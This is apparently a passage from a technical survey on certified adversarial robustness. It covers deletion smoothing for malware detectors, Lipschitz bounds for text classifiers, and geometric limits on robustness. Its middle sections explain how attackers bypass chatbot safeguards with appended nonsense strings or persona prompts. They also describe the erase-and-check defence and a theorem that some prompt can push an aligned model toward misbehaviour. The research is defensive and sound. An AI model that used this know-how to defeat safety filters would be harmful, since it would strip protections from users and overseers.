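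Deletion is enough because it can remove every trace of the adversary's edits. Suppose the adversary substitutes r characters. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all r of them, and the remaining text has the same distribution as a shortened copy of the original. If the winning class has a vote share of μ on the original, at most 1 − pʳ of the votes come from copies that keep any of the r positions. At least μ − (1 − pʳ) of the votes therefore go to the winning class whatever the substitutions are. This is at least one half when

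r ≤ log(1.5 − μ) / log p.

Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius, rounded down, holds for any mixture of edits. As with Gaussian smoothing, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

With p = 0.9 and a vote share of 90%, the radius is four edits, and a unanimous vote raises it only to six. Certifying even one edit requires p to be at least 0.5, so the classifier would have to classify "it is not working" from about eight of its 17 characters.

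Executable files have far more elements to spare. The table shows results for a malware detector on the Sleipnir2 dataset. Without smoothing, the detector was 98.9% accurate. The last column gives the formula's value for a unanimous vote.

| Deletion probability | Ordinary accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes |
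| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The median radius is at or near the maximum in every row, so the deletion probability limits the radius much more than the detector's confidence does. With a deletion probability of 99.5%, the certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes was 91%. Checking every file within that radius would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs of the detector, while smoothing takes a few thousand.

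A radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in the dataset. It still matters for malware, because Huang and colleagues found that 83% of the matches made by a widely used set of detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But they also tested six published attacks, and four made changes well beyond the distances the researchers could certify.

### A Lipschitz constant per edit

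*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out that the usual Lipschitz constant does not directly apply to text, because it assumes numerical inputs and an ℓp norm. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, instead bound how much the margin can change per character edit. Their method, LipsLev, gives a deterministic certificate and needs only one run of the network.

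The inner layers of a network produce sequences of vectors, so the proof also needs an edit distance for those. In the ERP distance, inserting or deleting a vector adds its length, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. If the longest character vector has length 2 and the two most different are 3 apart, one edit changes the first layer's output by at most 3. A convolution that reads ten characters at a time uses each character ten times, so its Lipschitz constant is a sum of ten effects. The product of all the layers' constants bounds how much one edit can change the margin.

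During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by its constant, so one edit can change the margin by at most 1. A margin of 2.3 therefore certifies robustness to two edits. For each dataset, the table gives results for the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. AG-News contains news articles to sort by topic, and SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews. The Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles.

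| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, one edit | True robust accuracy, one edit | Certified, two edits | Attacked accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80% | 38.80% | 62.07% | 13.93% | 46.47% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 18.69% | 45.22% | 1.83% | 26.11% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 31.37% | 67.43% | 5.90% | 59.77% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 91.33% | 92.00% | 75.33% | 79.33% |

Abad Rocamora and colleagues computed the true robust accuracy at one edit by testing every altered text, up to 85,686 of them for an AG-News article. Their attack came within 0.13 percentage points of the true value on all four datasets, while the certificate fell 23 to 36 points below it on AG-News, SST-2 and IMDB. On those three datasets, almost all of the gap between the upper and lower bounds is therefore due to the looseness of the certificate. At two edits there are too many texts to test, so nobody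 knows whether the same is true.

The constraint also greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. In a separate comparison on SST-2, ordinary training gave 86.1% accuracy, but the Lipschitz constant was about 450 and no sentence received a certificate. With the constant held at 1, ordinary accuracy fell to 65.6% and certified accuracy rose to 10.7%. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 56%.

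All these networks have a single convolutional layer and read one character at a time. Extending the method to transformers is difficult because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant and a tokenizer groups characters before the model reads them. A single typo can change how the tokenizer splits a word, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues do not yet know of a way to bound that effect.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) gives a certificate for large language models that read a written summary of network traffic and decide whether it is an attack. The method adds Gaussian noise to measurements that an attacker controls, such as packet sizes, before a program writes them into the prompt. This gives an ordinary ℓ2 radius for the measurements but no protection against edits to the prompt itself. The method needed fine-tuning on noisy examples,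 which raised certified accuracy on two datasets from between 14% and 57% to between 68% and 100%.

### Certified detection of harmful prompts

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but attackers have repeatedly bypassed the safeguards of deployed models. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, note that these attackers don't need to keep their changes small or hidden. They can add a string of nonsense longer than the request. A certificate for such attacks must therefore allow large additions. It can do so because it only has to guarantee that harmful prompts don't pass as safe, since attackers have little reason to make safe prompts look harmful.

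Erase-and-check uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Suppose the attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt P. The method runs the filter on the prompt it receives, then on the versions with the last 1, 2, …, d tokens removed, and reports harm if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is exactly P, so if the filter flags P, the method also flags P with any permitted addition.

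The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is thus at least the filter's accuracy on the same prompts before any attack, and establishing this bound requires no analysis of the filter's robustness. This accuracy was 92% on 520 harmful prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 prompts with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. If the filter misses a harmful request in its original form, the certificate gives no protection for it.

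The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. Suppose the received prompt has 50 tokens and d is 20. If the attacker may add tokens only at the end, the method needs 21 checks. If the attacker may insert one continuous block anywhere, the method must try removing every block of up to 20 tokens, which takes 811 checks. If the added tokens may be scattered, it must try removing every subset of up to 20 tokens, which takes about 10¹⁴ checks. In Kumar and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, the method took 0.30 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 20 tokens, but 28 seconds for only six scattered tokens.

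More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of safe texts, independently each time, 21 checks would flag 19% of safe prompts. The real rate is lower because the filter's mistakes on overlapping texts tend to coincide. With up to 20 tokens removed from the end, Llama 2 still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly. This accuracy is measured rather than guaranteed, but it should be reported alongside the guarantee for harmful prompts, because a useless filter that flags everything would also have a certified accuracy of 100%.

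The certificate covers up to d insertions, but no substitutions or deletions. A reworded request is a new prompt, which the filter has to recognise without any guarantee carried over from the original. The guarantee also covers only detection, so it does not limit how the chatbot would respond to a prompt that gets through.

### A limit for aligned language models

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper bound on robustness when the adversary may write a prompt of any length. The bound holds for every model that meets certain assumptions.

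They treat a language model as a probability distribution ℙ over texts, and give each sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. The theorem assumes that

ℙ = αℙ₋ + (1 − α)ℙ₊, with α > 0,

where ℙ₋ is an ill-behaved component whose average score is at most some negative number γ. It also assumes that ℙ₋ stays distinguishable from ℙ₊. However many sentences one has drawn from ℙ₋, the next one must be more probable under ℙ₋ than under ℙ₊, with an average log ratio above some β > 0. Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0 there is a prompt after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. Alignment training can make α tiny, but while α is positive, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as ℙ₋.

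This follows from Bayes' rule, because a prompt made of sentences typical of ℙ₋ is evidence that the text comes from ℙ₋, so the model gives that component more weight in its continuation. Suppose α = 0.001 and β = 1. The odds of ℙ₋ start at 1 to 999, and each sentence multiplies them by about e. After seven sentences the two components have roughly equal weight, and after twelve ℙ₋ has over 99%. Reducing α to one in a million adds only about seven sentences to each count.

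With a further assumption about how similar the components are, Wolf and colleagues prove that protective instructions placed before the user's text do not guarantee alignment either. In their tests on LLaMA models, prompts built this way moved the models' predictions towards those of an ill-behaved component. They also found preliminary signs that alignment training makes bad behaviour more distinguishable, which would shorten the prompts an attacker needs.

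Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires a model to have a component that keeps misbehaving, like a persona it can adopt. They summarise it as applying to any behaviour with a non-zero probability, but that condition is not enough. If a model produces a rude sentence 0.1% of the time, whatever came before, no prompt can make rudeness more likely. Texts that begin with a rude sentence could be treated as a separate component, but their later sentences look like any others, so the distinguishability assumption fails. Jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a character suggest that real models have components that keep misbehaving, but they don't establish this for every behaviour.

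The required prompt length also depends on β. If β were 0.01 instead of 1, the seven sentences in the example would become about 700, which might not fit in the model's input. Scoring each sentence separately is another simplification, since harmless sentences can add up to harmful instructions. Finally, the theorem covers only the model and does not show that any prompt would defeat both the model and a separate filter. A filter might well detect the prompts in the proof, which consist of openly ill-behaved text.

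*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a different kind of limit, the best possible trade-off between a model's average reward and its divergence from the original model. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to this limit in the paper's experiments. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under their main assumption, best-of-n sampling does not guarantee alignment against adversarial prompts.

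## Limits set by overlap between the classes

Some limits on adversarial robustness hold for every classifier on a given data distribution. The simplest comes from overlap between the classes. If an adversary can turn a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog into the same picture, any classifier must give that picture one label, so it misclassifies at least one of the two photographs.

### The best accuracy as a pairing problem

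Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this observation into an exact formula for two equally common classes. Optimal transport is the theory of the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. Here, a transport plan pairs each input from one class with an input from the other. A pair costs 0 if its members are at most 2ε apart, and 1 if they are farther apart. If D is the lowest average cost of any plan, then

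best robust accuracy = (1 + D)/2.

If every input in one class is more than 2ε from every input in the other, D is 1 and the limit on robust accuracy is 100%. If the inputs of the two classes can be paired so that the two in each pair are within 2ε of each other, D is 0 and no classifier does better than guessing under attack.

No classifier can exceed the limit. If the two examples in a pair are within 2ε of each other, the adversary can move either one to their midpoint, as in the earlier linear example, and the classifier's label there is wrong for one of them. In the optimal plan, a share 1 − D of the pairs are this close, so every classifier misclassifies at least a share (1 − D)/2 of examples under attack.

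Pydi and Jog give a short proof that some classifier comes as close to the limit as one likes. It uses Strassen's theorem, which states that D is the largest possible value of

p₁(B) − p₀(B²ᵉ),

where B is any closed set of inputs, p₁(B) is the share of class 1 inside B, and p₀(B²ᵉ) is the share of class 0 within 2ε of B. If B holds 30% of class 1 and only 10% of class 0 lies within 2ε of it, at least 20% of class 1 must have distant partners. Now let a classifier answer "1" at every point within ε of B and "0" elsewhere. It is right on every class 1 input in B, whatever the adversary does, and it can fail on a class 0 input only within 2ε of B. Its robust accuracy is therefore at least (1 + p₁(B) − p₀(B²ᵉ))/2, and a good choice of B brings this up to the limit.

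At ε = 0 the formula gives the accuracy of the best ordinary classifier, whose error is known as the Bayes error.

The 2ε rule assumes that any two points within 2ε of each other have a point halfway between them. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) notes that transport bounds are not exact for every attack model, except when the distance has this midpoint property. Under the distance described earlier, which puts any two different images 1 apart, an adversary with a budget of ε = 0.5 cannot change any image, yet every pair is within 2ε. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid this problem by checking directly whether two perturbation sets share a point, so their formula also applies to threat models without a distance, such as lists of permitted word substitutions.

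### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose the two classes are Gaussians centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction and |μ| = 2σ. Without an adversary, the best classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between the centres and is right with probability Φ(2) = 97.7%.

An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of ε = σ can shift every input by σ towards the other class. This leaves each class centre σ from the halfway boundary, so no classifier can tell the shifted classes apart with an accuracy above Φ(1) = 84.1%. The halfway boundary achieves this accuracy, because a change of length σ can bring an input at most σ closer to it. The upper and lower bounds on accuracy under attack therefore match, as the bounds did for the robust radius of a linear classifier. For any ε up to |μ|, the best achievable accuracy under attack is Φ((|μ| − ε)/σ).

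At ε = 2σ the adversary can make the two classes coincide, and the limit on robust accuracy falls to 50%. Pydi and Jog point out that the best classifier changes abruptly at this value. For larger ε, the best strategy is to give every input the same answer. The halfway boundary then does worse than guessing, with a robust accuracy of 31% at ε = 2.5σ, for example.

### Conflicts in a finite dataset

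For a finite set of images, the transport plan becomes a matching. An edge joins two points of different classes whenever their perturbation sets meet. A matching is a set of edges in which no two share a point, and each edge in it forces a separate error. When the two classes have equally many points of equal weight, the smallest possible number of errors equals the size of the largest matching. Bhagoji and colleagues note that their theorem is then essentially the König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory.

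Take six points on a line and a budget of 1, so points of different classes conflict if they are at most 2 apart. Class A has points at 0, 10 and 20, and class B has points at −1.5, 1.5 and 11. The A at 0 conflicts with the B's at −1.5 and 1.5, and the A at 10 conflicts with the B at 11. The largest matching has two edges, because two of these three conflicts share a point. Every classifier therefore makes at least two errors. A classifier that misclassifies the A's at 0 and 10 can be right on the other four points, so the best robust accuracy is 4/6, or 67%.

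For real images, the calculation needs only the distances between each image in one class and each image in the other. A program marks each distance as above or below 2ε and then solves a standard assignment problem.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, overlap between every pair of perturbation sets does not guarantee that all the sets share an input. Consider three equally likely points, one from each class, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. With an ℓ2 budget between 1 and about 1.15, each pair of perturbation sets overlaps, but no input lies in all three. With a larger budget, all three sets contain the centre of the triangle.

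Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, record such cases in a conflict hypergraph. Its hyperedges are sets of points from different classes whose perturbation sets all share some input. They allow the classifier to choose its label at random, with probabilities that the adversary knows. If q_v is the lowest probability of the correct label anywhere in point v's perturbation set, and p_v is the weight of v in the data, the best robust accuracy is the maximum of

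Σ p_v q_v, subject to q ≥ 0 and Σ_{v in e} q_v ≤ 1 for every hyperedge e.

The constraints hold because the probabilities of the labels at a shared input cannot sum to more than 1. In the triangle, the smaller budget allows q = ½ at every point, which gives a robust accuracy of 50%. A classifier that doesn't randomise can be right on only one of the three points. At the larger budget, the three values of q must sum to at most 1, so even a randomised classifier reaches only 33%. This difference doesn't arise under ℓ∞, because the perturbation sets are boxes with parallel sides, and such boxes always have a common point if every pair overlaps.

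With CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, building the hypergraph means considering about 10³⁷ sets. Dai and colleagues therefore discard large hyperedges. Removing these constraints cannot lower the computed limit, so it remains a valid upper bound on robustness. If only pairs remain, the triangle's limit at the larger budget is 50% instead of the true 33%.

To find out how much the truncation loses, Dai and colleagues also bound the best accuracy from below by generalising the Caro–Wei bound. The simplest version puts the points in random order and keeps each one that comes before all the points it conflicts with. No two kept points conflict, so some classifier is robust on all of them. A point with k conflicts is kept with probability 1/(k + 1). For the six points above, the expected number kept is 3.33, so at least four points can be classified correctly, and four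 is the exact maximum. On real data, they found that the two bounds closely matched at the budgets used in practice. Combining the limits for every pair of classes takes less computation but gave a very loose bound.

In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) reached the same kind of truncation from multimarginal transport, which matches groups of inputs from several classes at once. They solved the problem exactly as a linear programme or approximately with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast method for transport problems. They tested both methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

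Equivalently, the adversary moves the classes so that they overlap as much as possible, and the best robust accuracy is the smallest total mass that covers every moved class. At the triangle's smaller budget, the adversary splits each point's weight equally between two shared inputs. Each of the three shared inputs then receives 1/6 from each of two classes. A mass of 1/6 at each input covers both classes there, so the best robust accuracy is 3 × 1/6 = ½.

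*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the theory to the losses that networks minimise in training, and so bounds those losses directly. For cross-entropy, the constraints stay the same and the objective becomes the minimum of −Σ p_v log q_v. Suppose a cat with weight 0.9 conflicts with a dog of weight 0.1. Always answering "cat" gives the best robust accuracy, 90%. Giving "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 gives the lowest cross-entropy, 0.33. The accuracy limit already implies that the cross-entropy is at least 0.1, because −log q is never below 1 − q, but the new bound is more than three times as high. When no perturbation sets overlap, the lower bound is zero for both cross-entropy and classification error.

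### The limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the two-class limit for classes 3 and 7, using 2,000 training images from each. Pydi and Jog did the same kind of calculation for classes 3 and 5. In the usual CIFAR-10 numbering, class 3 is cats, class 5 is dogs and class 7 is horses.

| Images | Norm | Errors that overlap forces on the sample | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
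| MNIST, 3 and 7 | ℓ∞ | Almost none below 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, cats and horses | ℓ∞ | None up to about 0.2, or 51/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | ℓ∞ | None up to 40/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | ℓ2 | None at 3 | 0.14 to 0.42 |

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the limit drops to 50% simply because the adversary can turn any image into uniform grey. At the usual budgets, the limits do not restrict accuracy. The same holds for all ten CIFAR-10 classes together, because Yang and colleagues' measurements imply that the perturbation sets around images of different classes do not overlap at budgets below 27/255.

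Trained networks fall far short of these limits even on the images used to compute them. When Bhagoji and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks, the gap widened with the budget, most of all on CIFAR-10, where training no longer converged above an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. Dai and colleagues report a much larger gap with many classes than with two. Overlap in the data cannot explain these failures. Poor generalisation cannot explain them either, at least in the two-class experiment, because the networks had trained on the same images.

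A limit of 100% on a sample does not imply a limit of 100% on new images. Suppose someone labels photographs by tossing a coin. No classifier can exceed 50% accuracy on new photographs, even without an adversary. But the photographs in any sample are far apart, so the calculation finds no conflicts and gives a limit of 100%. The limit computed from a sample is on average at least as high as the true one, because the best classifier for the sample can fit patterns that are there by chance.

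### Estimates based on Bayes error

Accounting for inputs outside the sample requires estimating how each class is distributed between the known images. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimate the Bayes error of a data distribution altered to reflect the perturbations. For CIFAR-10, they derive an upper bound of 67.49% on certified accuracy and compare it with the best certified result from 2023, which was 62.84% at ε = 2/255.

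A limit that depends only on the data must apply to robust accuracy as well as certified accuracy. This limit therefore implies that every classifier fails on at least 32% of inputs under perturbations of up to 2/255. However, no two training images with different labels are close enough to conflict at that budget, and an ordinary network misclassifies only about 5% of unaltered test images. Most of the overlap must therefore come from the estimated distribution.

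Pydi and Jog show how strongly such an estimate can affect the result. Besides the raw images, they studied a distribution that surrounds each image with Gaussian noise, as some training methods do. When the noise's standard deviation was half the average distance between images of the two classes, the unavoidable error on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3 rose from 0 to 25%.

The formula for two Gaussian classes explains most of this. For two images at the average distance, each centre is one standard deviation (σ) from the halfway boundary, so the error is already 16% before any attack. An error of 25% at a budget of 3 corresponds to a σ of about 9, which is nine times the range from black to white in every colour value. The limit is valid for that noisy distribution, but it reveals little about photographs because noise this large would hide the picture.

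Zhang and Sun's limit of 67.49% at 2/255 also fits poorly with the results of attacks. The leading model on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and its robust accuracy at 2/255 must be at least as high as its robust accuracy at 8/255. If the limit were correct, AutoAttack would have to miss errors on at least 6% of the test images, even with four times the perturbation budget. Attacks can't rule that out. A certified accuracy above 67.49% at 2/255 would disprove the limit, but the highest in the earlier table of verified networks is 66.04%.

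The classes may still overlap in ways the samples do not show. Bartoldson and colleagues found altered images, within 8/255 of the original, in which people recognised a different class. These images would lower the limit only if genuine photographs of the other class also occurred nearby with some probability, and nobody has measured how often they do.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

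The transport formula gives the highest possible robust accuracy, but the classifier that reaches it may be less accurate on unaltered inputs than the best ordinary classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues show how this happens with Gaussian classes and an ℓ∞ adversary. If a feature's average value is smaller than the budget, the adversary can erase the difference between the classes in that feature.

Suppose one strong feature has mean 2 for one class and −2 for the other, and 900 weak features each have means 0.1 and −0.1. Each feature has independent noise with standard deviation 1. The table compares two classifiers at a budget of 0.2.

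| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary classifier, using all features | 99.98% | 6.7% |
| Best robust classifier, using only the strong feature | 97.7% | 96.4% |

Each weak feature is a poor predictor of the label, but together they predict it better than the strong feature does. The adversary can shift all of them at once, which is also why the ℓ∞ radius is so small for a linear classifier with many equal weights.

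Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that a similar conflict can affect every classifier. In their distribution, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and many weak features, which are Gaussian with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1. With 900 weak features and η = 0.1, the sign of their average predicts the label 99.9% of the time.

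An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can reverse the mean of every weak feature and leave the strong one alone. The weak features of an attacked input from class +1 then have the same distribution as those of an unaltered input from class −1. The strong feature equals +1 with probability 95% in the attacked input and 5% in the unaltered one. So any set of inputs is at most 95/5 = 19 times as likely among attacked inputs from class +1 as among unaltered inputs from class −1.

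Now suppose a classifier errs on a share δ of unaltered inputs. Its errors on class −1 are the inputs that it labels +1, and labelling an attacked class +1 input correctly also means answering +1. The probability of a correct answer under attack is therefore at most 19 times the error on unaltered inputs of the other class. Averaged over both classes,

robust accuracy ≤ 19δ.

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
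|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the result in the last row, as long as the perturbation budget is below 1. High robust accuracy is therefore possible in this distribution, but only if the classifier gives up the last few points of ordinary accuracy.

The usual objection to applying this theorem to real images is that their classes are well separated. In Tsipras and colleagues' distribution the classes overlap, because the strong feature is misleading 5% of the time and the adversary can erase the evidence that would correct it. When classes are more than 2ε apart, as Yang and colleagues found for the images they measured, the nearest-class rule described earlier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The theorem proves that a trade-off can exist, but not that one exists for CIFAR-10. If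 CIFAR-10 has no such trade-off, the accuracy that robust training loses comes from the training methods, the models or the limited data. The leading robust model on RobustBench is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary network on the same list, although it had far more training images.

Measured separation has the same weakness as the transport limits, since photographs with random labels would look just as well separated. Human vision offers evidence that doesn't depend on distances between sampled images. If people can correctly label both the originals and most of the altered photographs, then an accurate and fairly robust classifier exists. Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate that people are about 90% accurate at 8/255 suggests that they can, although the estimate comes from images altered to fool a network.

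## Limits set by high-dimensional geometry

The overlap limits in the previous section disappear when the classes are far enough apart. Another group of theorems starts from the errors a classifier already makes. In many high-dimensional spaces, even a small set of errors lies close to almost every input, so a model with good ordinary accuracy can still have poor robust accuracy.

### Concentration of measure

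If someone tosses 10,000 coins, the number of heads varies around 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. About 1% of outcomes have at least 5,117 heads. Half of all outcomes have at least 5,000 heads, and turning over at most 117 coins, or 1.2% of them, moves any of these outcomes into that 1%. With 100 million coins, the same change requires turning over at most about 0.012% of them.

Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. The concentration function α(ε) of a space is the largest probability that can lie farther than ε from a set of probability at least one half. In a concentrated space, α(ε) falls rapidly towards zero as ε grows.

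For Gaussian data, the exact rate is known. Let A be any set with probability Φ(a) under a standard Gaussian distribution, in any number of dimensions, and let A_η contain every point within an ℓ2 distance η of A. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that

P(A_η) ≥ Φ(a + η).

Half-spaces, which lie on one side of a flat boundary, grow most slowly and turn the inequality into an equality.

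Now let A be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, with probability δ. An adversary with budget ε can cause an error at every point of A_ε, so

robust accuracy ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) − ε ).

The table applies this to 3,072 dimensions, where a typical input has a length of about 55.

| Error rate | Half of all inputs lie within | As a share of typical length | 99% of inputs lie within |
|---|---|---|---|
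| 10% | 1.28 | 2.3% | 3.61 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.2% | 4.65 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.6% | 5.42 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 8.6% | 7.08 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, only doubles the distance. The distances in the table do not depend on the dimension d, but the typical length of an input grows as √d, so the change needed to reach an error shrinks relative to the input as d grows. The table shows the best case. If the classifier instead errs on the longest 1% of inputs, half of all inputs lie within 1.65 of an error, because the lengths vary by only about 0.7 around 55.

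Random noise rarely causes these errors. Even a random change as long as the input itself moves the input by only about 1 in any given direction, while the adversary needs to move it by 2.33 in one particular direction. For linear classifiers, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* proves that robustness to random noise exceeds adversarial robustness by a factor proportional to √d.

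### Theorems about classifiers that make some errors

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) studied the effect on the artificial task of deciding which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives the radii as 1.0 and 1.3, with points equally likely to come from either sphere. Gilmer and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples come from high-dimensional geometry combined with a low but non-zero error rate, rather than from a flaw in architecture or training. They proved an upper bound on the average distance to the nearest error and concluded that, for this dataset, the only way to make a model much more robust is to reduce its error rate.

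Among sets of equal area on a sphere, a cap, the part cut off by a flat plane, grows the least when expanded by a given distance. In 3,072 dimensions, if a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere, at least half of the points on that sphere lie within about 0.042 of an error. Yet a classifier that checks whether a point's length exceeds 1.15 makes no errors and has a robust radius of 0.15 everywhere. If a classifier errs anywhere on the inner sphere, its error rate there must be below about 10⁻¹⁶ for half of the sphere's points to be more than 0.15 from an error.

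The length rule shows that the spheres result does not cover an optimal classifier, at least for changes smaller than 0.15, although *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as doing so. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres can be learned from a modest amount of data. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. Linking every pair closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore connects all the inner points to each other and leaves the outer points with no links. The same paper notes that training standard networks to be robust on this task becomes extremely difficult as the dimension grows.

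*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument from spheres to any concentrated space, including the uniform distribution on a cube. The proof enlarges the error region in two steps. First, if the error region has probability above α(ε₁), enlarging it by ε₁ covers at least half of the space. Otherwise, the uncovered part would have probability above one half and the whole error region would be farther than ε₁ from it, so by the definition of α the error region would have probability at most α(ε₁), a contradiction. Then enlarging the region by a further ε₂ covers all but α(ε₂) of the space.

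Even if a nearby error exists, an attacker may not be able to find it quickly. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives polynomial-time attacks that work whenever the error probability is at least 1 divided by some polynomial in the dimension. Earlier work had found such attacks for inputs whose coordinates are independent.

*Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) draws on transportation-cost inequalities, which some distributions satisfy even though they are not Gaussian. Such an inequality says that turning the data distribution μ into another distribution ν takes an average movement of at most σ√(2·KL(ν‖μ)), where KL is the relative entropy, a measure of how much ν differs from μ. Restricting μ to a set of probability p gives a relative entropy of ln(1/p). Let the errors have probability δ, and let q be the probability of lying farther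 than ε from all of them. Moving one of these restricted distributions onto the other requires a distance of more than ε, so

ε < σ√(2 ln(1/δ)) + σ√(2 ln(1/q)).

With σ = 1, δ = 1% and q = 1/2, the right-hand side is 4.21, so at least half of all inputs lie within 4.21 of an error. The exact distance for Gaussian data is 2.33, so the more general argument gives a distance about 1.8 times as large here.

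### Theorems that also cover perfect classifiers

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a generator g produces each image from a list z of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and that g is smooth, meaning that a small change in z causes only a limited change in the image. In the simplest case, g has a Lipschitz constant L. The paper counts any changed prediction as a success for the adversary, so the theorem holds even if the classifier makes no errors on unperturbed images.

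For each class, they apply the Gaussian inequality to the set of all z that the classifier assigns to other classes. If no class has more than half of the probability, then

P(robust radius ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83%. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as z, which is at least √(d − 1), the change is small relative to that length whenever L is much smaller than √d.

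More classes make the limit stricter. With two equally common classes, half of all inputs lie within 0.67L of a changed prediction, and with ten, half lie within 0.36L. The two-class limit is exact if every step in z changes the image as much as L allows and the boundary is flat in the space of z. A classifier with many scattered regions is far less robust. In a checkerboard example with d = 100, by Fawzi and colleagues' formula, at least 99% of inputs lie within 0.05 of a changed prediction, compared with 4% for a flat boundary.

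They evaluated the limit on two datasets, using generators with d = 100. The table gives the change, as a share of typical image length, enough to alter the prediction for a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images. "Generated images only" means the altered image must also be one the generator can produce.

| Classifier | Generated images only | Any change |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for every classifier | 10% | 10% |
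| VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.83% | 0.20% |

For SVHN, the limit was 36%, while the best network reached 3.3% within the generated images and 1.4% for any change. The networks fell far below the limit, so the limit doesn't explain their weakness. One reason for the gap is that estimates of the generator's smoothness can be too pessimistic. In the space of the generator's input z, where smoothness plays no role, the CIFAR-10 limit was 1.6% and the networks reached 0.25% to 0.36%.

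A perfect classifier changes its prediction between two natural images only if their true labels differ, so for such a classifier the theorem implies that the classes themselves are close together. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 27.7, and 10% of that is about 2.8. In Pydi and Jog's sample, every cat was more than 6 from every dog. Both results can hold, because a sample of a few thousand images would rarely include such close neighbours, but the comparison depends on whether the generator models photographs well. Fawzi and colleagues similarly conclude that if small changes cannot fool human vision, then a smooth generator with a high-dimensional Gaussian input cannot describe natural images.

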